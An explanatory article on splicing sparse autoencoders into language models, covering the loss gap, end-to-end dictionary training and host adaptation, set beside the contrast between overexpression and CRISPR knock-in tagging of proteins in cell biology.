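# Training a network with a sparse dictionary in the loop, compared with endogenous protein tagging

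## Sparse dictionaries and what happens when one is spliced into a network

A sparse dictionary, which most papers call a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, the host network. It rewrites each activity vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set, which can contain millions. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Sparse dictionaries have therefore become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

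The rewritten vectors are approximate, though, and a host network that runs on them usually predicts worse than it did on its own. Researchers have tried to reduce this drop in performance by training the dictionary differently, by adjusting the host network around it, and by training the two together. The last two methods change the network being studied. Cell biologists face a similar choice when they attach a visible tag to a protein. They can add an extra gene copy that overproduces the tagged protein, or insert the tag into the protein's own gene.

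### Layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these experiments, each such activation has 768 numbers.

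A researcher learns little from reading the numbers one at a time, because a single unit tends to respond to many unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses about why. One is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The other, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. If both hold, it is natural to look for these directions, and to expect far more than 768 of them, with only a few mattering on any one token.

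### The encoder, the decoder and two ways to keep them sparse

A sparse dictionary does this in two steps. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $x$, which has $d$ numbers, into a longer list $z$ of $n$ numbers:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

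A decoder then turns $z$ back into an estimate of $x$, written $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the $n$ entries of $z$ is a latent, with an activation on the current token, $z_i$, and a fixed direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus an offset.

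With more latents than dimensions, a dictionary could reconstruct $x$ very well by switching on hundreds of latents at once, and nobody would learn anything from the result. Training therefore needs some pressure toward using few. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

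The constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. L1 penalizes the size of the activations, although the researcher wants to limit how many are nonzero. This penalty pushes every active latent below the value that would reconstruct best.

TopK removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

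and the training loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher now chooses L0, the average number of latents active on one token, directly, where before it took trial and error with $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries also reconstructed better than L1-trained ones at the same L0, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. A third variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it. Google DeepMind uses JumpReLU in the dictionaries it publishes for its Gemma models, so it will come up again.

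### Reading, and splicing with or without the error

No dictionary of this kind reconstructs its input exactly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation as the reconstruction plus an error term:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

What a researcher does with $\epsilon$ decides whether the host network's behavior changes.

In the simplest use of a sparse dictionary, the host network runs as usual, the dictionary receives a copy of each activation, and the researcher looks at which latents are active. The dictionary takes no part in the forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output, so it cannot change the output. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the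 reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term contains the rest, up to 35%. Its absence from the latents can mislead the person reading them, but it doesn't affect Claude's output.

A researcher can also put the dictionary into the forward pass and add the error back. The sum is then the original activation, and the output stays exactly as it was. The benefit is that the latents now sit inside the computation, where the researcher can change them one at a time. Moving the latents from $z$ to $z'$ while keeping the error gives

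$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

so that only the edit reaches the later layers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain why this matters. An experimenter who drops the error measures two things at once, the effect of the edit and the damage from imperfect reconstruction. They add that keeping the error does not guarantee a natural result, since the edited activation may be one that the host network would never produce.

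Marks and colleagues used this arrangement to trace how Pythia-70M, a small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to account for half of it. But the explanation included the error terms, which no one can interpret. Although they made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

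From here on, we use "splicing" in the strict sense of replacing $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and dropping the error. The remaining layers then run on $\hat{x}$, which changes the network's output.

### Why splice at all

One reason to splice in a dictionary without the error term is that adding the error back makes any dictionary look perfect. Even a dictionary that output only zeros would leave the host network's predictions intact, because the error term would then be the whole activation. To find out whether the latents carry what the later layers use, a researcher has to leave the error out and measure how well the network still predicts.

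Reconstruction error alone cannot show whether a dictionary captures what matters for the network's output. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that this may have little to do with how much the direction affects the output. A dictionary could use most of its latents to represent variation that has no effect on the later layers.

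The other reason is circuit tracing, which tries to follow a computation from latent to latent through several layers. If error terms remain, part of the path runs through them and can't be followed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse dictionary that predict the MLPs' outputs. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which were chosen to exclude very easy predictions. When they put the errors back and froze the attention patterns for a given prompt, the outputs matched exactly. They warn that even an exact match does not show that the two models work by the same mechanism, so they test this separately by perturbing both models and comparing the responses.

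Circuit work also requires several dictionaries at once, and the damage then becomes severe. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) spliced five dictionaries into Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, and the loss rose to almost 10 nats. This is worse than the loss of a model that ignores context and predicts tokens from their overall frequency.

### The loss gap

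The nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss, the usual score for a language model. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the average over the text, and lower is better. The loss gap is the rise that splicing causes:

$$\text{loss gap} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BASE}}$$

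The notation is Chen and colleagues'. Other papers call the same quantity splice cost, delta loss or cross-entropy increase.

A second measure compares the two sets of predictions directly and ignores which token was correct. If $p$ is the original network's distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the spliced network's, the KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

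The KL divergence between the original and spliced networks' output distributions is zero only when the two are identical. The loss gap can be zero, or even negative, when they differ, because the spliced network may do worse on some tokens and better on others. KL divergence is therefore a stricter measure of whether the spliced network still behaves like the original.

The best-known loss gap dates from 2024, when Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. With the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the measure that earlier papers had favored, which is the share of the loss caused by setting the activation to zero that the dictionary recovers. Zeroing the residual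 stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well on this measure. If zeroing added 10 nats, a score of 98.2% would still leave a gap of 0.18 nats. The compute figure makes the gap sound a little larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, and a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to a fairly modest rise in nats.

More recent results come in nats. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with $k = 64$ on the middle layers of nine open models and spliced each one in. They also tested a repair. In many language models a handful of activation values are enormous, so most of the variance lies along a single direction, and a dictionary can earn an excellent reconstruction score by getting that direction right and doing a mediocre job on the rest. Delisle and Tan took the direction out before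 training the dictionary and added it back, untouched, after decoding. Four of their models:

| Host network | Loss before splicing (nats) | Loss gap (nats) | Loss gap after the repair (nats) | Variance unexplained outside the dominant direction, before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 33.0% |
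| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 28.4% |

A gap of 0.08 nats means the host network gives the correct token about 8% less probability on a typical prediction, and a gap of 0.238 nats means about 21% less. These gaps are a poor guide to progress since GPT-4 because the hosts are much smaller, the dictionaries have only four latents for each dimension of the residual stream, and converting nats into compute would require a separate scaling curve for each model.

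The dictionary in the Qwen row accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. The repair cut its loss gap by 44% without changing the host network, so a large part of the gap that seemed to come from splicing itself was due to a fault in the dictionary. If an experiment closes half the gap by retraining the host, a better dictionary might have done as much.

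Pythia's dictionary missed less of the variance than Qwen's but had twice the loss gap. Within a single network, the two measures rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and loss gap when they held L0 fixed and varied only dictionary size. The relation does not hold across networks, or across sites in one network. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that dictionaries on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 models have consistently larger loss gaps than dictionaries on MLP or attention outputs, though they miss about the same share of variance. This is probably because a dictionary on one block's output disturbs only that block's contribution, while one on the residual stream disturbs everything that the earlier layers have passed on.

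### What can be trained

There are two sets of weights here, the dictionary's and the host network's, and researchers have trained them in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What moves | What stays fixed | What training aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc dictionary | The dictionary | The host network | Reconstructing the host's activations |
| End-to-end dictionary | The dictionary | The host network | Matching the host's original output with the dictionary spliced in |
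| Host adaptation around a fixed dictionary | The host network, or small additions to it | The dictionary | Matching the host's original output with the dictionary spliced in |
| Joint training | Both | Neither | Varies, but includes the spliced network's own predictions |

All the dictionaries described so far are post-hoc, except for a few in Gemma Scope 2 that McDougall and colleagues first trained on reconstruction and then briefly tuned on the output as well. Braun and colleagues introduced the end-to-end method for sparse dictionaries. Chen and colleagues adapted the host network with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added alongside its frozen weights. A dictionary is in the loop if it takes part in the forward pass or the loss while weights are changing, as it does in every case except the post-hoc one.

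While the host network is frozen, any reduction in the loss gap must come from the dictionary, and the original network remains available for comparison. Once the host is also trained, a small gap may mean that the dictionary captures more of what the original network was doing, or that the network has changed to suit the dictionary. The baseline also becomes ambiguous, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BASE}}$ could be the loss of the original network or of the adapted network with the dictionary removed, and a gap of 0.05 nats is a different result in each case. Interpreting each experiment therefore requires knowing which parts the researchers held fixed and which they trained.

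## Knock-in tagging and overexpression in cell biology

Cell biologists have long faced a similar problem. They cannot distinguish one kind of protein from the thousands of others in a living cell with a light microscope alone, so to follow one kind, they have to attach something visible to it. Both the attachment and the method of getting the cell to make the tagged protein may change how the protein behaves.

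### Two ways to make a protein visible

The usual tag is a protein, most often green fluorescent protein (GFP) or a relative, which glows one color when lit with another. A cell builds each protein by reading a gene, a stretch of DNA that specifies the order of the protein's amino acids. If a biologist joins the DNA sequence for GFP to the end of another protein's sequence and removes the stop signal between them, the cell builds the two proteins as one chain. The glow then shows where the protein is from second to second. Afifi, Colussi and Perez-Leal (2026), in *CRISPR Gene Tagging for Illuminating Endogenous Protein Dynamics*, give the mass of a fluorescent protein as 25–30 kilodaltons, about the same as some of the proteins it tags, and warn that it can interfere with their folding, location or function.

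Overexpression leaves the cell's own gene unchanged. The biologist puts the joined sequence on a separate piece of DNA, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) or a virus, and delivers it into the cell, which then makes the tagged protein alongside its own untagged one. The added gene often yields many times the natural amount of protein, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Better tools, better medicines*. The surplus makes images brighter, but many proteins work in groups with fixed proportions, and too much of one can disrupt the group or collect where the protein doesn't normally go.

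A knock-in puts the tag into the cell's own gene. The standard tool is CRISPR, in which a short guide RNA leads a cutting enzyme, Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA. The biologist picks a guide that directs Cas9 to cut close to where the tag should go, usually the start or the end of the gene. The cell may repair the cut by rejoining the loose ends directly, which often adds or deletes a few DNA letters, or by copying from a second piece of DNA that matches the sequence on both sides of the cut. The biologist supplies such a piece, with the tag's sequence in the middle. If the cell copies it, the tag becomes part of the gene and every daughter cell inherits it. The gene's native controls still set how much of the protein the cell makes, and when.

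Copying happens only in dividing cells, and it is the rarer outcome. In induced pluripotent stem cells, which researchers make by returning adult cells to an embryo-like state, Afifi and colleagues put the success rate below 1% without selection. Even so, the OpenCell project tagged 1,310 human genes in one cell line, and the Allen Institute for Cell Science has stem-cell lines for 61 structural proteins.

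### Endocytosis, measured both ways

Cells take in molecules from their surface mainly through clathrin-mediated endocytosis. Clathrin assembles into a coat on the inner side of the membrane, the coated patch bends inward to form a pit, and another protein, dynamin, gathers around the neck and pinches the pit off as a vesicle. Under the microscope, tagged clathrin appears as a spot that brightens, lasts seconds or minutes, and vanishes.

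In early films of mammalian cells, most of which overexpressed the tagged proteins, the process appeared wasteful because about half of the pits never became vesicles. In yeast, where biologists had tagged the proteins at their native genes, the process appeared regular and efficient. Mammals might really differ from yeast, or the excess protein might have interfered with the process.

Doyon, Zeitler and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid and efficient clathrin-mediated endocytosis revealed in genome-edited mammalian cells*, tested this with zinc finger nucleases, an older tool for cutting DNA at a chosen site. They tagged clathrin light chain A and dynamin-2 at their native genes. They compared an edited line with its unedited parent and with two lines that overexpressed tagged clathrin, and followed tens of thousands of spots. They also measured the uptake of transferrin, an iron-carrying protein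 that enters cells by this route. Measuring uptake doesn't require a clathrin tag, so the untagged parent line can serve as a reference. Endocytosis was faster and more efficient in the edited cells than in the cells in earlier work, and Doyon and colleagues concluded that the process is highly sensitive to the levels of its proteins.

In *A Clathrin light chain A reporter mouse for in vivo imaging*, Grimm, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2022) cite longer-lived pits in overexpressing cells as a reason to tag the native gene. But Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Investigation of Clathrin-Mediated Endocytosis Using Genome Editing*, describes long-lived clathrin spots in stem cells with native levels of clathrin. The spots became highly dynamic once the cells had turned into fibroblast-like cells. A difference between an edited line and an overexpressing line of another cell type could therefore come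 from the cell type, so the fairest comparison is between lines with the same parent.

More detailed numbers come from Grassart, Cheng and colleagues (2014), in *Actin and dynamin2 dynamics and interplay during clathrin-mediated endocytosis*, who filmed one of the lines that Doyon and colleagues had edited. Clathrin spots lasted 48 seconds on average and dynamin spots 18 seconds. Of all clathrin spots, 56% lasted longer than 20 seconds, and 91% of these recruited dynamin. Only 5.9% of the shorter-lived spots did. The share of all clathrin spots that reached the pinching step was therefore about

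$$0.56 \times 0.91 + 0.44 \times 0.059 \approx 0.54$$

This is close to the success rate researchers had estimated before, even though these cells made both proteins from their native genes. The earlier estimates used different criteria, so part of the agreement may be coincidence. But overexpression cannot fully explain the apparent waste.

Much of the rest seems to come from how sites were counted. *Machine-Learning-Based Analysis in Genome-Edited Cells Reveals the Efficiency of Clathrin-Mediated Endocytosis* describes cells that express tagged clathrin and AP2, another protein that defines endocytic sites, at native levels. A trained classifier picked out the authentic sites, which contained both proteins from beginning to end and almost always formed vesicles. Spots with only one of the two proteins behaved differently and probably belong to other processes, so most of the pits counted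 as failures may not have been pits. Similarly, a large part of the Qwen dictionary's loss gap came from a fault in the dictionary rather than from splicing itself.

Some findings from overexpressing cells also hold in gene-edited cells. *A noncanonical role for dynamin-1 in regulating early stages of clathrin-mediated endocytosis* notes that in both, dynamin arrives in a burst just before the vesicle pinches off. But overexpression could not provide a reliable count of molecules, because untagged dynamin would be missing from the count and surplus tagged dynamin might inflate it. Grassart and colleagues used a line in which every copy of the dynamin-2 gene carried GFP, and divided the brightness of each event by that of a single GFP molecule. In 56% of the 40 events they analyzed, about 26 dynamin molecules gathered, enough for one turn around the vesicle's neck.

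For their timing measurements they used a different line, in which some gene copies had no tag, to limit any effect of the tags on the process. This aim conflicts with getting a full count, which requires a tag on every molecule.

### Distortions that come from the tag

Native regulation keeps the amount of protein normal, but the attached tag can still do harm, as bacteria with tagged ClpP show. ClpP is part of a machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, and it works as an assembly of many identical copies. *Localization of general and regulatory proteolysis in Bacillus subtilis cells* describes bacteria that made GFP-tagged ClpP under normal regulation. Glowing clusters appeared in almost all of the more than 200 cells, averaging 1.4 per cell, mostly near the cell ends. After ten minutes at 50°C, the average rose to 4.5. This pattern could easily be mistaken for the cell placing its machinery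 where it needs it and making more clusters under stress.

Other researchers then devised a test that doesn't require an image of the protein. If a cell keeps its Clp proteins in one or two clusters, division will often leave one daughter with most of them, and the two daughters will break down proteins at much more different rates than if the proteins were spread evenly. The researchers ran this test on *Escherichia coli* with and without the tag. The untagged Clp proteins were evenly distributed, and many common fluorescent proteins caused severe clustering, probably because fluorescent proteins attract each other slightly. In an assembly of many tagged copies, these weak attractions add up and hold whole assemblies together. The researchers also retagged five other proteins thought to cluster, using the fluorescent protein least likely to pair up, and the results suggested that tags had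 caused those clusters too.

The direct evidence is from *E. coli*, and *Update on the Protein Homeostasis Network in Bacillus subtilis*, a review, concludes only that the location of the *B. subtilis* proteins should be re-examined. One test also cannot show whether a tag is reliable in general. *Spatial and temporal distribution of ribosomes in single cells reveals aging differences* points out that the artifact depends on the tagged protein. Yellow fluorescent protein, for example, spreads evenly on its own, so its clustering when fused to one protein does not mean it will cluster when fused to another.

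A smaller tag should disturb the target protein less. OpenCell used a split fluorescent protein, in which the target carries a piece of about 16 amino acids and the cell makes the larger piece separately. The two pieces fluoresce when they bind. This reduces the problem of tag size, but the cell has to make a second foreign protein.

### Compensation and selection

The cell around the protein can change as well. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* recounts the best-known example, which Rossi and colleagues found in zebrafish. Fish with a mutation in *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels, had no obvious defects. Fish in which the researchers had temporarily blocked the same gene, with a molecule that interferes with its RNA, had severe vascular malformations. Related genes, the Emilins, had become more active in the mutants but not in the temporarily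 blocked fish. The mutants had apparently compensated for the loss of *egfl7*, which makes it less likely that the two groups differed only because the blocking molecule was toxic.

El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, write that such responses to a gene knockout were reported in yeast as early as 1969 and that the mechanisms are poorly understood. One trigger is the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene. The response is also unreliable. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, it can be present in older fish with the mutation but absent in younger ones.

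All of this concerns broken genes, and a clean knock-in doesn't break the gene, so a tag gives less reason to expect compensation. But editing is not always clean. Most animal cells carry two copies of each gene, and while one copy takes up the tag, the cell may repair a cut in the other by rejoining the ends, losing or gaining a few DNA letters, which can disable that copy. The line then makes less of the protein than its parent did, and might also produce the faulty RNA that sets off compensation. So even under native regulation, cells may not make the native amount of a protein. In *Genome edited human stem cells*, the edited cells made as much clathrin as the unedited parent line but only about half as much dynamin-2.

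Selection is harder to avoid because so few cells are edited. *An open-source FACS automation system for high-throughput cell biology* describes how, for OpenCell, a machine measures the fluorescence of each cell in the edited pool and keeps the brightest 1%. This is meant to find the cells that took up the tag, but the brightest cells may also be the ones that make the most of the protein. Other systems include a gene for antibiotic resistance that works only after correct insertion. Afifi and colleagues report that when researchers inserted several tags this way and applied all the matching antibiotics, at least 98% of the surviving cells carried every tag. This is excellent evidence that the edits worked, but it doesn't show whether the survivors resemble the cells that died, some of which may have taken up a tag and done badly with it.

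### How biologists check a tagged line

The basic control is the untagged parent line. *Dynamic caveolae exclude bulk membrane proteins* studied caveolae, small pockets in the cell membrane, by tagging two of the proteins that form them. The researchers used antibodies to compare these proteins in unmodified, overexpressing and edited cells. They then imaged edited and unedited cells with an electron microscope, which needs no fluorescent tag, and found that neither the shape nor the number of caveolae had changed.

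Functional tests check whether edited cells still work normally. Afifi and colleagues describe stem cells with a tag on α-synuclein, a protein that accumulates in Parkinson's disease. Neurons made from these cells had normal electrical properties. *Generation of a CLTA reporter human induced pluripotent stem cell line* reports that a stem-cell line with tagged clathrin had normal chromosomes and could still differentiate. These are good checks of the cell's health, but they could miss a fault in the process the tag is meant to reveal.

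To check a tagged protein's location, a biologist can try an unrelated tag or use an antibody to find the untagged protein. Antibodies can confirm a suspicious result. *Polar localization of the ATPase ClpV-5* describes a bacterial protein that formed clusters when tagged at its native gene. The tagged protein still worked, and antibodies had already shown the untagged protein forming clusters in another species. For *Non-invasive and label-free 3D-visualization shows in vivo oligomerization*, researchers cut bacteria into slices 50 nanometers thick, marked the native protein with gold-carrying antibodies, and used the slices to reconstruct its distribution. This method avoids fluorescent tags but can only show dead cells.

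A tagged protein can pass a functional test and still form abnormal complexes. FtsQ helps bacteria divide, and many laboratories have used a GFP-tagged version because it can replace the original. *A 1 MDa protein complex containing critical components* reports that most of the tagged protein was in different complexes from the large one that contains untagged FtsQ. Even a small tag at the other end of the protein, which also left FtsQ functional, produced extra complexes. A biologist who used these bacteria to find FtsQ's partners could have listed some that it doesn't normally have. Ameisen and colleagues gave much the same warning about their replacement model.

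### How far the comparison carries over

None of these biologists had neural networks in mind, and the pairings below are only an analogy.

| Arrangement | Nearest counterpart in cell biology | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc dictionary, spliced in | Overexpressing a tagged protein | Overexpression adds a surplus beside the original. Splicing removes the original and puts in an imperfect copy. |
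| End-to-end dictionary | Redesigning the tag until the cell works normally | A biologist tries a few designs. Training adjusts millions of dictionary weights toward the right output. |
| Host adaptation around a fixed dictionary | Selecting cells that tolerate the tag | Selection keeps variants that already exist. Training creates the change it rewards. |
| Joint training | Raising an animal with the tag in its genome from conception | The animal inherits a genome that evolved without the tag. A network trained from scratch inherits nothing. |

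A post-hoc dictionary that only reads activations does not belong in the table. It is more like antibody staining, which can mislead the observer without affecting the process, because the process has already run.

The first pairing, between overexpression and splicing in a dictionary, is the weakest. Overexpression does harm mainly by producing too much protein, whereas a spliced dictionary passes on the right number of reconstructions, one for each activation, but with part of the content missing. The shrinkage from an L1 penalty is something like a dosage error, but TopK dictionaries avoid it and still leave a loss gap. Mechanically, splicing looks more like a knock-in with a bad tag, because the altered version replaces the original. It resembles overexpression mostly in that the researcher adds a foreign part to a finished system, and the system then works worse.

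Knock-in tagging and host adaptation both put the probe inside the system and tend to bring performance back toward normal, but for different reasons. An edited cell behaves better than an overexpressing one because the biologist has disturbed it less, and nothing in the procedure adjusts its other genes to suit the tag. Host adaptation adjusts the network's other weights to suit the dictionary, which is closer to growing cells with a harmful tag and keeping those that cope. A biologist would regard that as a possible flaw in the cell line and would want to know what had changed in the cells, even if they grew normally.

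A network researcher can make a more exact comparison than a cell biologist, because a saved network is an exact copy of the original, while sister cells always differ a little. The researcher can run the same text through the network before and after adaptation. Joint training from scratch gives up this advantage. Grimm and colleagues can compare their mouse with untagged mice of the same strain, but a network that has had a dictionary in it since its first training step has no earlier version without one. The nearest substitute is a second network trained separately without a dictionary.

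## Training the dictionary end to end while the network stays frozen

A post-hoc dictionary learns to reproduce a network's activations, and researchers measure how much its reconstructions increase the network's loss only after training, by splicing them in. Braun and colleagues spliced in the reconstructions during training instead. They kept the host network frozen and scored the dictionary by what the network predicted from its reconstructions. Their experiments show that a frozen network can give nearly the right output while the layers between the dictionary and the output compute something different, even though keeping the host unchanged seems like the least invasive way to put a dictionary in the loop.

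### Three losses

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, with the dictionary on the residual stream at the input to layer 6, halfway through the 12 layers (numbered from zero). Braun and colleagues trained each dictionary on about 410 million tokens of web text and gave it 46,080 latents, 60 for each dimension of the residual stream. As a baseline, they trained post-hoc dictionaries, which they call local, with the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$.

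The end-to-end loss drops the reconstruction error. If $y$ is the original network's distribution over next tokens and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution after splicing, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The loss has no term comparing $\hat{x}$ with $x$, so the dictionary can output any vector from which the remaining layers produce the right predictions.

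Braun and colleagues worried about this freedom from the start, so they also tried a loss that compares the two runs at every layer after the splice. With $x^{(k)}$ for the original activation at layer $k$ and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ for the activation there in the spliced run,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

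where $L$ is the number of layers, $l$ is the layer with the dictionary, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added terms ("ds" is for downstream). The sum begins one layer after the splice, so this loss has no reconstruction term at layer 6 either. The dictionary may leave out whatever the later layers don't use, provided that the later activations still come out right.

### How the gradient gets through frozen layers

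Freezing a layer means that the optimizer leaves its weights alone. The layer is still a function with a derivative, so the gradient can pass through it on the way back to the dictionary. One training step with the KL-only loss goes like this:

1. Run the original network on some text and store its predictions $y$.
2. Run it again as far as layer 6, encode the activation $x$ into latents $z$, decode them into $\hat{x}$, and put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$.
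3. Run the remaining layers on $\hat{x}$ to get $\hat{y}$, and compute the loss.
4. Go backward from the output. At each frozen layer, multiply the gradient by the transpose of that layer's Jacobian $J_k$, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs.
5. Use the result to update the decoder and, through $z$, the encoder. Leave the host's weights as they were.

The fourth step amounts to the chain rule:

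$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial \hat{x}} = J_6^\top J_7^\top \cdots J_{11}^\top \, \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial \hat{x}^{(12)}}$$

where $\hat{x}^{(12)}$ is the activation that leaves the last layer. The result is a list of 768 numbers, one for each dimension of $\hat{x}$, that gives the effect of a small change there on the final predictions. The later-layer terms add their own gradients at each layer along the way.

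With the local loss, the gradient at $\hat{x}$ is just $2(\hat{x} - x)$, so training pulls the reconstruction toward the original activation by the same rule in every direction. The KL loss weights the directions. For a small error $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon^\top J^\top F J\, \epsilon, \qquad F = \text{diag}(y) - y y^\top$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of everything from layer 6 to the scores that the network converts into probabilities. An error along a direction that $J$ maps to zero costs nothing, and the dictionary can use its latents elsewhere. This is the whole advantage of the method. It is also the source of its main weakness, since many different values of $\hat{x}$ lead to nearly the same $y$.

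### Fewer latents for the same loss gap

Braun and colleagues picked one dictionary of each type with a similar loss gap at layer 6, where the original network's loss is 3.139 nats:

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A latent counts as live if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens. The KL-only dictionary needed about 40% as many active latents per token as the local one to preserve the same performance. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar ratios. At equal L0, from 50 to 300 active latents per token, both end-to-end types had less than 45% of the local dictionary's loss gap.

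The live-latent counts are weaker evidence because a higher learning rate also reduced them, while barely worsening the loss gap. The three losses produced gradients of very different sizes, so some of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 may come from larger updates.

The end-to-end dictionaries took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local ones, with the largest ratio at layer 2, where the gradient passes through the largest number of frozen layers. At layer 6, on one A100 GPU, the local dictionary took 4 hours 45 minutes and the end-to-end ones about 11 hours 20 minutes. Braun and colleagues tried giving the local dictionary more compute by doubling its training data and, separately, by enlarging it from 60 to 100 latents per dimension. Neither change noticeably helped.

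Some of the saving has a clear and harmless cause. At layer 10, the original activations vary a good deal along one direction that hardly affects the output. When Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along this direction with the component from another text, leaving out the first token, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the 30 directions of greatest variance. The local dictionary reproduced this direction faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from it. The dictionary with later-layer terms reproduced it poorly and had two latents in the same region. In this case, the less accurate reconstruction better reflects what the network uses.

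### The same output by another route

The KL-only dictionary also left the activations at every layer after the splice much further from their original values than the local dictionary did, although the two had the same loss gap. This departure from the original is harder to justify than the earlier ones.

Much of the difference between the spliced and original activations was in length. Excluding the first token of each text, the KL-only dictionary's output at layer 6 averaged 31% of the original activation's length, compared with 92% for the local dictionary. GPT-2 can tolerate this because each block normalizes its input before using it. But the block then adds its full-size output to a residual stream that has shrunk, so the output is about three times as large relative to the stream as it normally would be. Rescaling the activations before comparing them greatly improved the match, but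 the overall pattern remained.

Braun and colleagues also trained each type of dictionary again with a different random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the training text. For each latent, they looked for the most similar direction in the other copy. Local dictionaries learned similar latents both times, but the KL-only ones learned quite different latents. Apparently, many sets of directions produce the right output through GPT-2's later layers, and the seed determines which set training finds. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to identify the variables the network itself uses.

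Adding the later-layer terms to the loss largely fixed both problems. The resulting dictionary had nearly the same reconstruction error as the local one in the last several layers, and its latents were stable across seeds. It needed 36.8 active latents, more than the KL-only dictionary's 27.5 but still little more than half the local dictionary's 69.4. The match in later activations is partly a result of training for it directly, so the stability across seeds, which no loss term targets, is more convincing.

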